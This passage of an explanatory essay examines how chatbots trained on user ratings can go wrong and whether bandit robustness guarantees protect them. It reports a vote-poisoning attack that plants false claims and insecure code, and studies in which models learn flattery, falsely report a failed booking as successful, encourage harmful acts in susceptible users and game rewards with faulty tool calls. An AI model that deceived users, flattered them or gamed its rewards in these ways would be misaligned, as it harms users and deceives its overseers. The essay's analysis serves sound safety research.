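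Tests on a smaller version indicate where the gain came from. The reward model rated 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. Training the chatbot to copy users' messages lowered this to 79.0%, while training it directly on their ratings raised it to 85.1%. Training a reward model on the ratings, and then using it to label all the replies, raised it to 89.5%. Feedback from real users was therefore useful despite the trolls, and it helped most when a model smoothed out individual ratings. Xu and colleagues also point out that copying users doesn't suit assistants that follow instructions, because users don't want the assistant to give them instructions in return.

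### False votes on a rare subject

A few hundred false ratings may be enough to change what a chatbot claims about a particular subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write messages and vote on the replies but can't edit the replies or the training data. The attacker upvotes any reply that contains their false claim and downvotes correct replies.

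Most of the experiments used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single ratings. For each rated reply, KTO tries to reduce the loss

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)),

where σ is the logistic curve and f is 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against. The number r is the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began, z is the average of r over the model's possible replies to the same message, and β sets the scale. A positive vote therefore makes a reply more likely compared with the alternatives. The loss from one vote always lies between 0 and 1, so no single vote can dominate the training, but many votes for the same claim all push in the same direction.

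The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from an existing collection of ordinary feedback. The attacker tried to make the model present a fictional animal as real. In a test with two answers to choose from, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the attacker phrased the messages. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

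The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. False feedback that makes up 1% of the data can move a single click rate by at most one percentage point, but it can have a much larger effect on what a chatbot says about one subject, because most honest ratings concern other subjects. If 10,000 honest ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, each subject gets ten, and 100 false votes on one subject outnumber the honest ones ten to one. The false sports click in the linear model did so much damage for the same reason.

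The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 examples, it did not repeat the claims about the animal or the financial news. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The effect was stronger for code. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do something more often when it already does it sometimes than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

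They also repeated the attack with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from choices between two replies. They describe the results as comparable, but the figures they report are much lower, at 11% in the test with two answers and 5% in open-ended answers. The team also tested whether an attacker could get GPT-5, a commercial model, to produce false claims on request, but it trained only small open models on the votes. Developers of commercial chatbots may filter feedback or limit the votes from each account. The study therefore shows that a model can learn false claims from votes alone, but not how many votes it would take with a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

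### Sincere ratings that reward bad replies

Chatbots that learn from their users can do harm even when nobody attacks them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful, may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

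The usual tests did not stop the update. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version, and most automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no separate results for each, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

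The experiment with "Love" reactions better isolates the effect of a feedback signal. The developers compared three versions of the chatbot that gave different weights to a prediction of whether the user would leave this reaction. Each version received at least a million messages from randomly assigned users. A moderate weight increased the reactions by 9.7% and a high weight by 28%, but the version with the high weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Coding assistants can go wrong in similar ways. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making faulty tool calls, or to put off edits by asking needless questions.

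Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious harm with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, talked to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When all of these users rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

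In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and it encouraged them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues say the result holds without such hints.

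A contextual bandit would do the same. Suppose 98% of users give frank advice an average rating of 0.8 and encouragement a rating of 0, while the other 2%, the susceptible users, give frank advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. Being frank with everyone gets an average rating of 0.790, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 0.802. Over a million conversations, the frank policy has a regret of 12,000, measured in ratings. A separate copy of UCB for the 20,000 conversations with susceptible users would be frank in at most about 220 of them, and a better learner would stop being frank even sooner.

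The remedies in the study were only partly effective. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot learned much of the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than a lie about a ticket. Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

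The users were simulated, and their ratings may exaggerate how often real people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call their own set-up unrealistic in the setting where the chatbot advises people whether to try something risky. Still, the results with 2% of users suggest that a chatbot can learn to give harmful replies even if few people reward them, as long as it can recognise those people.

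### Do bandit guarantees protect such a chatbot?

Bandit algorithms can limit the regret from false feedback, so it is tempting to conclude that a chatbot trained on ratings can be protected in the same way. None of the descriptions above mentions a chatbot that uses such an algorithm. Training in batches would be no obstacle, since BARBAR also changes its plan only between epochs. But the argument also needs five premises:

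1. False feedback is small compared with honest use.
2. Every reply has a clean reward.
3. A single user can change the model only a little.
4. The reward for a reply doesn't depend on earlier replies.
5. Average regret is the right measure of harm.

#### How much of the feedback is false

The BlenderBot 3 data give some support to the idea that most ratings are honest, since even hostile users gave many sensible ones. But attackers have more influence when few replies are rated, and users rated only about 4.5% of BlenderBot 3's replies, even though 31% of users gave some feedback. At that rate, if 1% of replies go to attackers who rate every one, the attackers supply about 18% of the ratings.

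Even a small number of false votes can mislead the chatbot if they concentrate on one subject, as the attack with 100 examples showed. Weighting ratings by uncertainty addresses this problem, and RCDB does this for choices between two replies. However, the guarantees weaken as the number of features d grows. For CW-OFUL, the regret bound is of order d√T + dC. With a million ratings and 1,000 features, d√T alone is a million, so the bound would hold even if the chatbot failed in every conversation. A language model has far more than 1,000 adjustable weights, so a useful guarantee for realistic models would have to depend on some much smaller measure of complexity.

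#### Whether a clean reward exists

Users who sincerely reward flattery do not corrupt the feedback. This was the case with both the GPT-4o update and the simulated therapy users. A robust algorithm would learn to flatter or manipulate such users more reliably, because it would also resist trolls who vote against flattery.

The developer can measure something other than users' reactions. In the booking setting, the clean reward could be whether a valid booking exists, and paid verification would work well because a program can check the airline's records. Advice about someone's life may have no such record, and paid annotators can also prefer agreeable answers. Asking users again after some weeks would capture some of the consequences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if users' ratings were good. This policy doesn't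 define a clean reward either, but it means that a launch doesn't depend on ratings alone.

#### How much one user can do

In the bandit model, a false rating uses at most one unit of the corruption budget, and KTO similarly limits the loss from each rating. But neither limits how many ratings one person can submit, so the developer has to do that, for instance by counting at most ten per account. The attacker in the experiment with the fictional animal would then need 20 accounts to submit the 200 examples.

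Such a cap also helps to set C. If the developer believes there are at most 500 false accounts, C is at most 5,000. The developer needs an estimate like this because agnostic algorithms give much weaker guarantees against users who see a reply before they rate it. User-level filtering can reduce the number of false accounts that get through, but the subtle trolls in SafetyMix show that an attacker can exploit a filter.

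#### Replies that influence later ratings

The evidence contradicts the assumption that rewards are independent of earlier replies. In the simulated advice setting, the chatbot persuaded users to try something harmful, and they then gave better ratings because they had enjoyed it. Repeated training also makes rewards depend on earlier replies, since the replies of one version produce the feedback used to train the next. Ju and colleagues did not study whether mistakes grow or correct themselves over such cycles. BlenderBot 3x improved in each of three rounds, but paid annotators helped its developers label the data.

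One solution is to treat a whole conversation as a single round. If the chatbot chooses between two replies in each of ten turns, there are at least 1,024 possible sequences. For a million conversations, this raises √(KT) from about 1,400 to 32,000, and a real chatbot has far more than two possible replies. Reinforcement learning handles such sequences more efficiently. Wei, Dann and Zimmert's 2022 method deals with corrupted feedback in that setting, but its main guarantees cover problems with a limited number of situations or a linear structure. The guarantees also apply only if each sequence starts afresh, so they don't cover lasting effects on a user.

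It is less clear whether longer conversations make manipulation worse in practice. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result.

#### Harm that disappears in the average

Low average regret is a reasonable goal for headlines, where the worst outcome is a missed click. For a chatbot, a rare but serious mistake can matter more than many small ones. Suppose false votes make it give dangerous medical advice on a subject that one in 10,000 users asks about. In a million conversations, this happens about 100 times. If each case adds 1 to the regret, the total is about 100, far below √T = 1,000. The chatbot could therefore satisfy its regret guarantee even though the attack succeeds every time.

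The developer could penalise dangerous replies much more heavily than a missed thumbs-up, but would first have to recognise them. They could also require low regret for each group of users separately. This would help a small, neglected group whose ratings were sincere and sensible, but not the susceptible users in the therapy setting, whose own ratings favour the harmful replies. To find this kind of harm, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of messages used in training, because general tests may never include the people the chatbot has learned to treat differently.
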